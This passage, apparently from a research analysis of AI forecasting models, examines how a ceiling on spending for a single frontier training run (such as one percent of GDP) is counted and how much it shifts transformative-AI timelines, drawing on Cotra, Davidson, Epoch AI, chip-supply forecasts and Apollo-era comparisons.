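If unconstrained spending would be a tenth of the ceiling, the formula reduces it by only about 5 percent. If unconstrained spending would equal the ceiling, actual spending is 63 percent of the ceiling, and if it would be twice the ceiling, actual spending is 86 percent. Eventually, spending grows only as fast as GWP, for which the central estimate is 1.9 percent a year.

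When spending reaches the ceiling depends heavily on how fast it grows. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised its range for annual growth from 34–91 percent to 146–246 percent, because it decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. The technical appendix still has the older rates. Starting from $61 million in 2023, uncapped spending reaches the median ceiling in about 2030 at the newer rates and in about 2040 at the older ones.

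Even if spending grew 11 percent a year, the highest rate Hadshar derives from the superforecasters' answers, it would not reach the low end of Epoch AI's range until the 2090s.

### From a spending limit to a chip forecast

A ceiling that binds in the 2040s matters less to forecasters who expect very capable AI within a few years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its AI 2027 scenario in April 2025. The scenario's *Compute Forecast* starts from bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projects that the world's AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips by December 2027. It projects that the leading company's share will grow 1.5-fold a year, so that company's compute will grow about 3.4-fold a year. This split is close to Davidson's, but it uses chips instead of dollars and a company instead of a single training run.

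The group's newer model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), takes the same approach. It predicts when AI will fully automate coding and then AI research. The forecasters project compute separately, year by year, and feed the projection into the model. They expect growth to slow as developers run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and hiring, but they give no maximum share of GDP. Projecting slower growth in the leading developer's compute and staff made their median date for a superhuman coder about a year later. They also report that the Full Takeoff Model, rerun with newer data, predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. That leaves spending even less time to grow, so Davidson's ceiling has become less relevant to his own model's forecast.

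The 2026 updates did not change these compute projections. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mainly revised estimates of how quickly AI's coding ability is improving. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, expected more capital expenditure on AI than in December, but the group had not yet changed the inputs. The update added an explicit simulation of the leading model's training run, so users can see what happens if a policy reduces the compute available for it.

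The weakness of a projection made outside the model is that AI's success can't fund more chips. In Davidson's simulation, AI makes larger runs affordable by speeding up economic growth and hardware research. The AI Futures Model leaves out any such speed-up in chip production. Halstead tried to compensate in some simulations by manually setting a maximum of two, five or ten years between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

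Europe 2031 gives the most detailed account of what might slow chip production. In its forecast, which follows the AI Futures Project's unpublished work, world AI capacity grows from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The main bottleneck is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. Around 700 EUV machines should exist by 2031, and in theory they could have produced 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards. If half of their capacity goes to AI, they would produce 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast.

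Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* projects a slowdown based on how companies invest. It estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and deploying the result. Companies also want to see returns before they commit to the next step. On current trends, someone would own a trillion-dollar cluster of chips in about 2030, but longer lead times move that to about 2035. A trillion dollars is about 0.8 percent of this year's GWP, but that is the price of the whole cluster, and a single run would use up only part of it. The projected slowdown does not imply that spending would stop at one percent.

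*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. In its illustrative forecast, AI reaches a 50% success rate in 2033 on tasks that take a person one month of work. If the earlier trend continued, AI would reach that point in 2029. Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI 2030* and expects investment and training compute to keep growing exponentially until 2030.

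Up to about 2031, a chip forecast is better than a ceiling based on GDP. Factories and lithography machines take years to build, so forecasters can count most of what will exist, whereas all the GDP shares in these models are guesses. But a chip forecast limits the size of a training run without limiting its price, and forecasters have little evidence about chip supply once there is time to build new factories. Forecasts that extend into the 2040s still need some assumption about spending.

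| Model | Year | What it limits | Level | Growth before | Growth after | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | 2020 | Compute for one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Doubles every 2 to 2.5 years | 3% a year | Cost of past megaprojects |
| Davidson, training | 2023 | Compute for one run | About 1% of GWP | Fraction doubles or triples yearly, then world spending doubles every 3 years | Same as GWP | AI's possible share of income; largest practical share of chips |
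| Davidson, hardware research | 2023 | World spending on chip research | 1% of GWP | 17% a year | Same as GWP | Ratio of research to chip sales |
| Epoch AI, Direct Approach | 2023 | Compute for one run | 0.0137–1.46% of GWP | 146–246% a year | Same as GWP, about 1.9% a year | Spending can't outgrow world output forever |
| AI 2027 | 2025 | World supply of AI chips | No fixed cap | 2.25-fold a year to 2027 | Not applicable | Supply-chain bottlenecks |
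| Epoch AI, lead times | 2025 | Speed of scaling | No fixed cap | 2.2-fold a year | Slows with each tenfold increase | Longer projects; waiting for returns |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | 2025, updated 2026 | Leading developer's compute | No fixed cap | Separate projection | Gradual slowdown | Limits on chips, investment, energy and hiring |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | World AI compute | About 370 gigawatts in 2031 | 2.2-fold a year | 1.25-fold a year by 2031 | EUV lithography |

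## What counts as spending on one training run

A ceiling of one percent of GDP allows very different amounts of AI training depending on how a run's cost is counted. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost $40 million. The $800 million is the upfront cost, the price of everything the run needs, although this estimate leaves out the building. The $40 million is the amortised cost, which counts only electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run.

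The amortised cost is the better guide to what a developer gives up by doing a run, since the chips remain useful for years afterwards. But somebody has to raise the money for the upfront cost before the run can start. If the developer rents its chips, it pays something close to the amortised cost and the cloud provider has to fund the rest.

### How to price a run

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of its release. Developers rarely disclose how long a run took, so the researchers worked with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. They looked up what each chip cost as part of a server and added about 23 percent for the network that connects the servers.

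They then assumed that chips lose value at the rate at which newer chips offer more performance per dollar, or 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. A chip that is a year old when the run starts is worth 72 percent of its original price. The cost of the run is roughly:

amortised hardware cost = value of a chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Chips depreciate at a yearly rate of 0.32 (0.14 × ln 10). For example, 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each cost $300 million to buy, but running them for 876 hours, a tenth of a year, uses up only about $10 million of that value. Electricity is an additional cost. On average it made up 9 percent of the total, compared with 44 percent for the chips, 29 percent for the rest of the servers and 17 percent for the network.

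By this measure, the cost of frontier runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Growth was about threefold a year when the researchers excluded models trained on Google's own chips, whose cost they had to estimate because Google doesn't sell them. Multiplying chip-hours by cloud rental prices instead gave almost the same growth rate but costs about twice as high, probably because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Rental prices also move with the market, so an identical run can become more expensive to rent. Epoch AI reports that the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in 2026 because supply was tight.

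The 2.4-fold figure is out of date. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. That fits its other estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that AI chips have recently gained 49 percent a year in performance per dollar.

### How long a run can last

A developer could get more computation out of the same chips by running them for longer. The trouble is that algorithms and chips keep improving, and a long run has to start with old ones. Suppose a developer wants a finished model by a certain date. If the run lasts L years and methods and hardware together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute the developer gets for a given hardware budget is proportional to:

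L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that hardware gets 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. These rates make g about 1.4 and the best run length 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months given uncertainty in the trends. An earlier version of the analysis also counted growing budgets, which favour starting later and running for less time. Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight because engineers can add newly bought chips during a run.

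The length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and at that pace it would reach the limit around May 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to keep compute growing at the same rate.

Developers also have good reason to stop well before 8.6 months. By the formula above, a 100-day run gets 71 percent of the effective compute of an 8.6-month run on the same budget and occupies the chips for only 38 percent of the time. If the owner writes off the hardware's price evenly over four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7 percent of it and an 8.6-month run about 18 percent. A single run therefore can't sensibly use up more than about a fifth of its cluster's price.

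### The final run and the work around it

The costs above are for the final run, which produces the model a company releases. Before it, researchers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that never leave the company. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the large run as a bet and says a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits the money.

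Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Counting all of this compute raises the amortised hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million. Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost for the four models they examined in detail.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked at whole companies instead of single models. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6 percent of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the stock market.

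OpenAI's ratio of about ten to one is at the top of the range Cotra assumed for the cost of a whole project relative to its final run, and it doesn't include salaries. But some of OpenAI's research was for later models or led nowhere, so charging all of it to that year's releases probably overstates what they cost. The estimate of 1.2 to 4 is probably too low, because it relies on evidence from older models such as GPT-3. The right multiplier for a frontier model today is probably between the two. Denain and Wu also note that their comparison is in dollars, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so final runs make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

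The chips used for training also run models for users, which the industry calls inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. A data centre's full price is therefore a poor measure of what its owner spends on training.

The boundaries of a training run are not sharp, either. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they went, so much of the training is the same kind of computation as serving users. Denain and Wu count this stage as part of the final run, but they put generating synthetic data under other research. It can also be unclear when a new run begins. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1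 by training V3 further. Under that rule, a company could spend a lot on extending an old model without starting a new run.

### What the largest runs cost in 2026

The most expensive training run with a published estimate is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. The cost comes to $490 million whether it is calculated from rental prices or from depreciation and electricity. Both calculations use the same number of chip-hours, which is quite uncertain because it relies on vague public statements by xAI. Their agreement therefore supports the price per hour but not the size of the run.

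The Grok 4 run cost about 0.0004 percent of this year's GWP and 0.0015 percent of US GDP, close to what forecasters expected for 2025. Cottier's all-things-considered guess in 2023 was $380 million. In 2020 dollars, the run cost roughly $400 million, between Cotra's conservative forecast of $300 million and her main forecast of $1 billion.

Epoch AI's database showed no costlier run a year later. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the database to track the record for the most expensive run, which had risen only about tenfold from GPT-4 to July 2026. OpenAI has probably broken that record since. According to Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a Chinese news report from September, GPT-6 Astra was the largest training run in OpenAI's history. The report says the company used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training.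 It gives no cost, but a rough estimate is possible.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a 200-megawatt AI campus holding about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at $8.2 billion. At 72 chips a rack, 100,000 chips need a campus of about 240 megawatts, costing $9.7 billion. If OpenAI used comparable hardware, a 100-day run would cost about $0.7 billion and an 8.6-month run about $1.9 billion, counting running costs and writing off the hardware over four years. These figures could be too low, since Caijing gives only a minimum number of chips and the later stages of training cost extra. Extrapolating the Grok 4 estimate to September 2026 at 3.5-fold growth a year gives $2.1 billion.

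A reasonable estimate for the most expensive run of 2026 is therefore $1 billion to $2 billion, or about 0.001 percent of GWP. Cottier and colleagues projected from the older 2.4-fold trend that the record would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027, which looks about right. They also cite an April 2024 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. No published estimate for 2024 comes near that, and Denain and Wu estimate that all of OpenAI's final runs from that year's budget cost about $500 million in total.

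The best models don't always come from the largest runs. In Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, so at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, each of those Claude models would have cost less than $100 million. Yet Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI had typically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI notes that it did not do so for GPT-5. A company's compute budget can grow quickly while its final runs stay small, so growth in total AI spending is weak evidence that runs are approaching the ceiling.

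### One developer's share of the world's compute

A developer can't use more chips for a run than it owns or rents, and no developer has most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In the table, one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
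|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these total 6.1 million, out of perhaps 16 million in operation worldwide. The rest go to smaller developers, companies running openly available models, and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that determine what people see on social media.

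A single run uses a small part of one developer's share of the world's compute. If OpenAI devoted half of its compute to research and development in 2025, and a tenth of that to final runs as in 2024, those runs took about 5 percent of its compute. That is 0.5 to 0.75 percent of the world's compute, divided among several models. Grok 4's run was similarly small, using about 0.2 percent of the chip-hours that the chips operating at the end of 2025 could provide in a year. Davidson's practical limit of 10 percent of a year's world compute would allow a run more than 50 times as large as Grok 4's.

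The fraction is higher while a run is under way. A 240-megawatt cluster like the one priced above for GPT-6 Astra would have been about an eighth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI could devote more of its chips to one run, but only by cutting back on experiments or on serving the users who bring in revenue.

A developer could also obtain a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20 percent of the world's compute between them. Their compute grows a third faster than the world total each year, and their combined share reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of chips.

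### One percent of US GDP, counted four ways

Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of about $41 billion per gigawatt covers chips, buildings and power supply. At that price, $326 billion, or one percent of this year's US GDP, would pay for a campus of about 8 gigawatts. If the owner writes off the campus evenly over four years, a 100-day training run accounts for $22 billion of its cost, or 0.07 percent of GDP. Operating the campus for those 100 days adds about $2 billion.

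Writing everything off over four years is a simplification, because buildings and power lines, which make up about a third of the campus's price, last much longer than chips. If they last 20 years, the run costs about $17 billion instead of $22 billion. Epoch AI models the full yearly cost of owning and running an AI data centre at $8.5 million per megawatt, which gives $15 billion to $19 billion for this run, depending on whether the 8 gigawatts include the power used for cooling. Applying Cottier and colleagues' faster depreciation to the whole campus would give $29 billion. These estimates are all within a factor of two of each other, while confusing the upfront cost with the amortised cost changes the figure about fifteenfold.

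The table compares the results of spending the same $326 billion on different things. Every case uses a four-year write-off and excludes running costs.

| What costs one percent of US GDP | Price of the campus | Size of the campus | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole campus, bought upfront | $326 billion (1% of GDP) | 8 gigawatts | $22 billion for 100 days |
| A developer's compute for a year, divided like OpenAI's | $1.3 trillion (4%) | 32 gigawatts | $16 billion for all final runs |
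| A run of 8.6 months, amortised | $1.8 trillion (5.6%) | 44 gigawatts | $326 billion |
| A run of 100 days, amortised | $4.8 trillion (14.6%) | 116 gigawatts | $326 billion |

The campus in the last row would be almost four times as large as the whole world's AI capacity at the start of 2026.

Cotra's ceiling belongs in the last two rows. She originally used rental prices to work out how much compute a dollar buys, so her one percent limits something close to the amortised cost. Davidson's ceiling also limits something close to the amortised cost, because he multiplies a year's spending on compute by the fraction that one run uses. Spending in Epoch AI's Direct Approach model is probably also close to amortised cost, because it starts at $61 million in 2023, much closer to GPT-4's amortised cost than to its upfront cost.

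This further weakens Cotra's comparison with megaprojects, whose costs included their facilities. A run at her ceiling would need a campus worth at least 5.6 percent of a year's GDP, compared with about 3.6 percent for Apollo. A single buyer could reach her ceiling without outspending Apollo only if somebody else had already built most of the hardware for other purposes and would rent it out. That is possible, since the industry's yearly investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. But the ceiling would then depend on how much AI hardware the world builds in total, which has little to do with the cost of past government projects.

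Forecasts of upfront cost can make spending on a training run look closer to the ceiling than it is. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, Epoch AI measures "investment in the largest training run" by the price of the hardware, and its median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030. That price is more than 60 percent of a ceiling set at one percent of this year's US GDP, but a 100-day run on the cluster would use up about $14 billion, or only 4 percent of the ceiling.

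## How much the ceiling moves the forecast date

A ceiling ten times higher lets developers afford a training run ten times larger, but it changes the forecast date by only a few years. In Cotra's model the difference is about 3.8 years. At recent rates of progress in chips and algorithms, it would be less than two years, unless slower growth in compute also slows progress in algorithms. If developers can afford a transformative training run before spending reaches the ceiling, the ceiling doesn't affect the date.

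### Deriving the effect

Once spending reaches the ceiling, budgets can grow only as fast as the economy. Economic growth of 3 percent adds about 0.013 orders of magnitude to the budget each year, so nearly all further growth in effective compute has to come from better chips and algorithms.

Suppose one forecaster sets the ceiling at one percent of GDP and another sets it k times higher. Their forecasts are identical until spending reaches the lower ceiling. In the second forecast, spending then keeps rising until it is k times as high as in the first. From then on, effective compute grows equally fast in both, and the second forecast stays log10(k) orders of magnitude ahead. The time the first forecast needs to make up that distance is:

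years saved = log10(k) ÷ growth in effective compute at the ceiling, in orders of magnitude a year

The full saving applies only if a transformative run needs so much compute that spending reaches both ceilings first. If spending reaches only the lower ceiling before the run, the saving is smaller. The formula omits the growth rate of spending, but that rate determines when spending reaches the ceiling and therefore whether the formula applies.

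### Cotra's model

According to Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best-guess inputs have spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each doubling about every two and a half years. Together they raise effective compute by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, but this falls to 0.26 once spending reaches the ceiling of one percent of US GDP. Effective compute therefore takes 11 years to grow by four orders of magnitude below the ceiling and 15 years at it.

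By the formula, raising the ceiling tenfold makes the forecast date about 3.8 years earlier (1 ÷ 0.26). Switching from US GDP to GWP raises the ceiling about fourfold, which makes the date 2.3 years earlier.

The table shows when a run becomes affordable under three ceilings, depending on how much compute it needs. The calculation starts from Cotra's $1 billion run in 2025 and her original estimate of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, and assumes that algorithms had become four times as efficient since 2020.

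| FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Ceiling of 1% of US GDP | Ceiling of 1% of GWP | Ceiling of 10% of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2033 | 2033 | 2033 |
| 10^35 | 2047 | 2047 | 2047 |
| 10^38 | 2058 | 2056 | 2055 |
| 10^40 | 2066 | 2063 | 2062 |

Davidson gives 10^35 FLOP as the median requirement in Cotra's report. On this path, developers can afford that much just before spending reaches one percent of US GDP, so the ceiling hardly affects the middle of her forecast. The ceiling matters slightly more in her actual model, where spending follows a logistic curve and slows well before the ceiling. In that model, a tenfold higher ceiling would bring the median forward by a year or two.

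The ceiling has its largest effect late in the century, because Cotra also caps FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. At her rates, FLOP per dollar reaches its maximum in the 2070s. Once algorithmic efficiency has also reached its maximum, effective compute grows only with the economy. A ceiling ten times higher then brings the forecast date forward by 78 years, but only for requirements not yet met in the model by that point.

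The change in probability is a better measure for those decades. Between 2050 and 2100, affordable effective compute in the model grows by very roughly four to six orders of magnitude, and the chance that it is enough rises by 32 percentage points. A tenfold higher ceiling would therefore raise the chance of having enough compute by a given year by roughly five to eight points.

Uncertainty about the compute requirement affects the forecast date far more than uncertainty about the ceiling. Raising the ceiling tenfold has the same effect as lowering the requirement tenfold, but the medians of Cotra's hypotheses about the requirement run from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, a span of about 13 orders of magnitude, while Epoch AI's wide range of ceilings covers only two.

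### Recent rates of progress

Chips and algorithms have both improved faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI puts the growth in chip performance per dollar at 49 percent a year, or 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The rate for algorithms is much less certain. A 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, collects estimates that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars. Its own best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Much of this drop probably comes from better training data, which the post counts as software progress along with better algorithms.

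*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower figure of about threefold a year. It tracks how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell for openly available models, then removes the part due to cheaper hardware. The figure is based on the cost of running models, so it is only a rough guide to training.

| Assumed algorithmic progress | Growth at the ceiling, orders of magnitude a year | Saved by a tenfold higher ceiling | Saved by using GWP instead of US GDP |
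|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess, with her hardware trend | 0.26 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| Twofold a year (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 0.49 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Threefold a year (*The Price of Progress*) | 0.66 | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| Tenfold a year (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.19 | 10 months | 6 months |
| Fiftyfold a year (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 1.89 | 6 months | 4 months |

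On these figures, setting the ceiling at one percent of GWP rather than one percent of US GDP changes the forecast date by about a year at most. But the figures all depend on the assumption that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate after spending growth slowed to 3 percent a year.

### If algorithms depend on compute

That assumption may be wrong, because some algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests this with small experiments. It finds that for runs of 10^16 FLOP, ten years of algorithmic progress could bring only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. An earlier estimate for the field as a whole was 22,000-fold.

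The move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models accounts for 72 percent of the measured algorithmic progress at 2023 levels of compute, counted in orders of magnitude. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run, so part of this measured progress may come from bigger runs. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. At the ceiling it would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, and any progress that depends on bigger runs would slow too.

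*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that all algorithmic progress depends on compute. In its model, new algorithms come from experiments, and compute limits how many experiments researchers can run. Algorithmic efficiency eventually grows in proportion to the compute used for experiments, so if compute grows half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast.

This changes the formula. A k-fold higher ceiling now pays for k times as many experiments as well as a k-fold larger training run, so it improves the algorithms too. The rate of algorithmic progress cancels out, leaving:

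years saved = log10(k) ÷ (growth in FLOP per dollar + economic growth)

At current rates the denominator is 0.186 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold higher ceiling brings the forecast date forward by 5.4 years. Basing the ceiling on GWP instead of US GDP brings it forward by 3.2 years. These are upper estimates because the ceiling covers only one training run, and a developer that had reached it could still spend more on experiments.

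The same model implies that AI progress would slow sharply at the ceiling. It measures progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If growth in all research compute slowed as much as growth in training compute would at the ceiling, the doubling time would rise to about 26 months.

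Later milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. In the researchers' forecast based on OpenAI's spending projection, the delay for month-long tasks is four years at a 50 percent success rate and seven years at 80 percent.

The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share algorithms. Task length rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, and a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within them. This result supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test whether new algorithms depend on compute. The gains also levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

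The experiments on transformers have a similar weakness. They used at most 10^18 FLOP, and according to the newsletter post, their results are extrapolated five orders of magnitude beyond that. The post also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if progress depends mostly on bigger training runs.

The model also assumes that a shortage of researchers, human or AI, doesn't hold back progress. If it does, AI systems that do research could keep algorithms improving even after compute slows. Such systems are already in heavy use. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers has recently been doubling about every month.

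A tenfold higher ceiling moves the forecast date by ten months if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute at all, using Epoch AI's best guess, and by 5.4 years if it depends on compute entirely. The true figure is probably in between, since experiments need compute but better data has also helped without it.

### When a run would reach one percent

Spending is on course to reach the ceiling much sooner than Cotra expected. If costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million in 2025, as in Epoch AI's older trend, a single training run will cost one percent of US GDP in early 2033 and one percent of GWP in late 2034. At the more recent rate of 3.5-fold a year, it will reach those levels in late 2030 and late 2031. These dates assume that the economy grows 3 percent a year. Starting from $1 billion to $2 billion in 2026 moves them by little more than half a year. Cotra's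 dates for one percent of US GDP, 2042 to 2047, are later because she assumed that spending growth would slow sharply after 2025.

Chip supply may end the trend before spending reaches the ceiling. One percent of US GDP in 2033 would be about $400 billion in today's dollars. At today's prices, a 100-day run costing that much would need a campus of about 140 gigawatts. Europe 2031 projects only 370 gigawatts of AI capacity for the whole world in 2031. Spreading the same spending over 8.6 months would require about 54 gigawatts, which is more plausible but still far more than any one developer has now.

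A company's whole compute bill would pass the same mark much earlier. Anthropic's bill, now almost $10 billion a quarter, is growing fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's is growing threefold, from about $50 billion this year. At those rates, both bills would exceed one percent of US GDP in the first half of 2028. Only a small part of each goes to final training runs, however.

The ceiling may be reached earlier without becoming more important, because the compute for transformative AI may also become affordable earlier. If algorithms have become three times as efficient every year since 2020, Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was equivalent to about 2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, training costs grow 2.4-fold a year and chips improve at their current pace, developers could afford Cotra's median requirement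 of 10^35 FLOP in about 2031, two years before spending reached one percent of US GDP. If algorithms improve only twofold a year, developers could afford that requirement in 2033, the same year spending reached one percent.

The 2031 date is a weak forecast of transformative AI because it relies on Cotra's estimate of the compute required and on the assumption that efficiency gains measured on today's benchmarks apply equally to a transformative model. But it suggests that the ceiling mainly affects the forecasts of people who think transformative AI needs more compute than Cotra's median estimate, or who expect algorithms to improve slowly.

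### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median answers were $35 million for the largest run in 2024, then a doubling every 8.4 years. Hadshar entered these and other answers into Cotra's model, but kept Cotra's one-percent ceiling and her estimates of the compute required. The superforecasters' answers implied so little growth in spending that the ceiling had no effect on their dates.

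| Inputs to the model | Median date for transformative AI | Compute affordable by 2050 | Compute affordable by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess (2020) | 2050 | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | About 2065 | 32% | 71% |
| Superforecasters, median | About 2090 | 20% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | After 2100 | 7% | 31% |

Hadshar assumed slower growth in spending and also changed the inputs for chips and algorithms, which together moved the median date by about 40 years. The doubling time of spending made the biggest difference of any single input. In Cotra's model, a tenfold higher ceiling would move the date by only a year or two. For forecasters trying to improve the model, estimating how fast spending grows is therefore a higher priority than estimating the ceiling.

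In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75 percent, while the model gave about 35 percent with their inputs. They therefore did not expect transformative AI around 2090, and evidently either doubted other parts of the model or defined transformative AI more strictly.

Their spending forecast has already proved far too low, mainly because of its growth rate. The starting figure of $35 million for 2024 was only slightly too low, since GPT-4's final run had cost about $40 million by 2023. But doubling every 8.4 years would bring the largest run to only about $300 million in 2050, and Grok 4's run passed that in 2025. Even their most aggressive answers imply only about $1 billion in 2050, which the most expensive run of 2026 has probably already reached. If the cost of the largest run grew only as fast as the economy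 from now on, it would still be more than three times their median forecast for 2050.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median | Recent estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) | $490 million (2025) |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 7 to 10 months |
| FLOP per dollar doubles every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 4 to 8 months |

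Cotra's growth rates have also been too slow so far. The comparison is a little unfair to both Cotra and the superforecasters, because their doubling times are averages over decades and the recent estimates cover only a few years. The superforecasters' doubling time for FLOP per dollar was also based on a question about retail prices, which left out some improvements specific to AI.

Forecasters in the tournament tended to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions settled so far. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts in the field gave them 24.6 percent. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

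## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as yardsticks

Cotra's one percent figure is based on two American government programmes: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Annual spending on each peaked at about 0.4 percent of US GDP, and annual spending on all of NASA, the space agency that ran Apollo, peaked at about 0.8 percent. In total, the Manhattan Project cost about 1 percent of a year's GDP and Apollo cost 2.4 percent or more. One percent is therefore a fair round number for what a government might spend in a year on one technical goal, but it is a poor guide to the most anyone would spend on one training run.

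### What the two programmes cost

These shares usually come from Stine (2009), *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Some politicians wanted a crash programme in energy research, and Stine compared the two precedents with what the government had already spent on energy.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
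|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and Apollo took equal shares of GDP, but Apollo took more than twice as large a share of the federal budget. This is because the budget was much smaller relative to GDP in the 1960s than during the Second World War.

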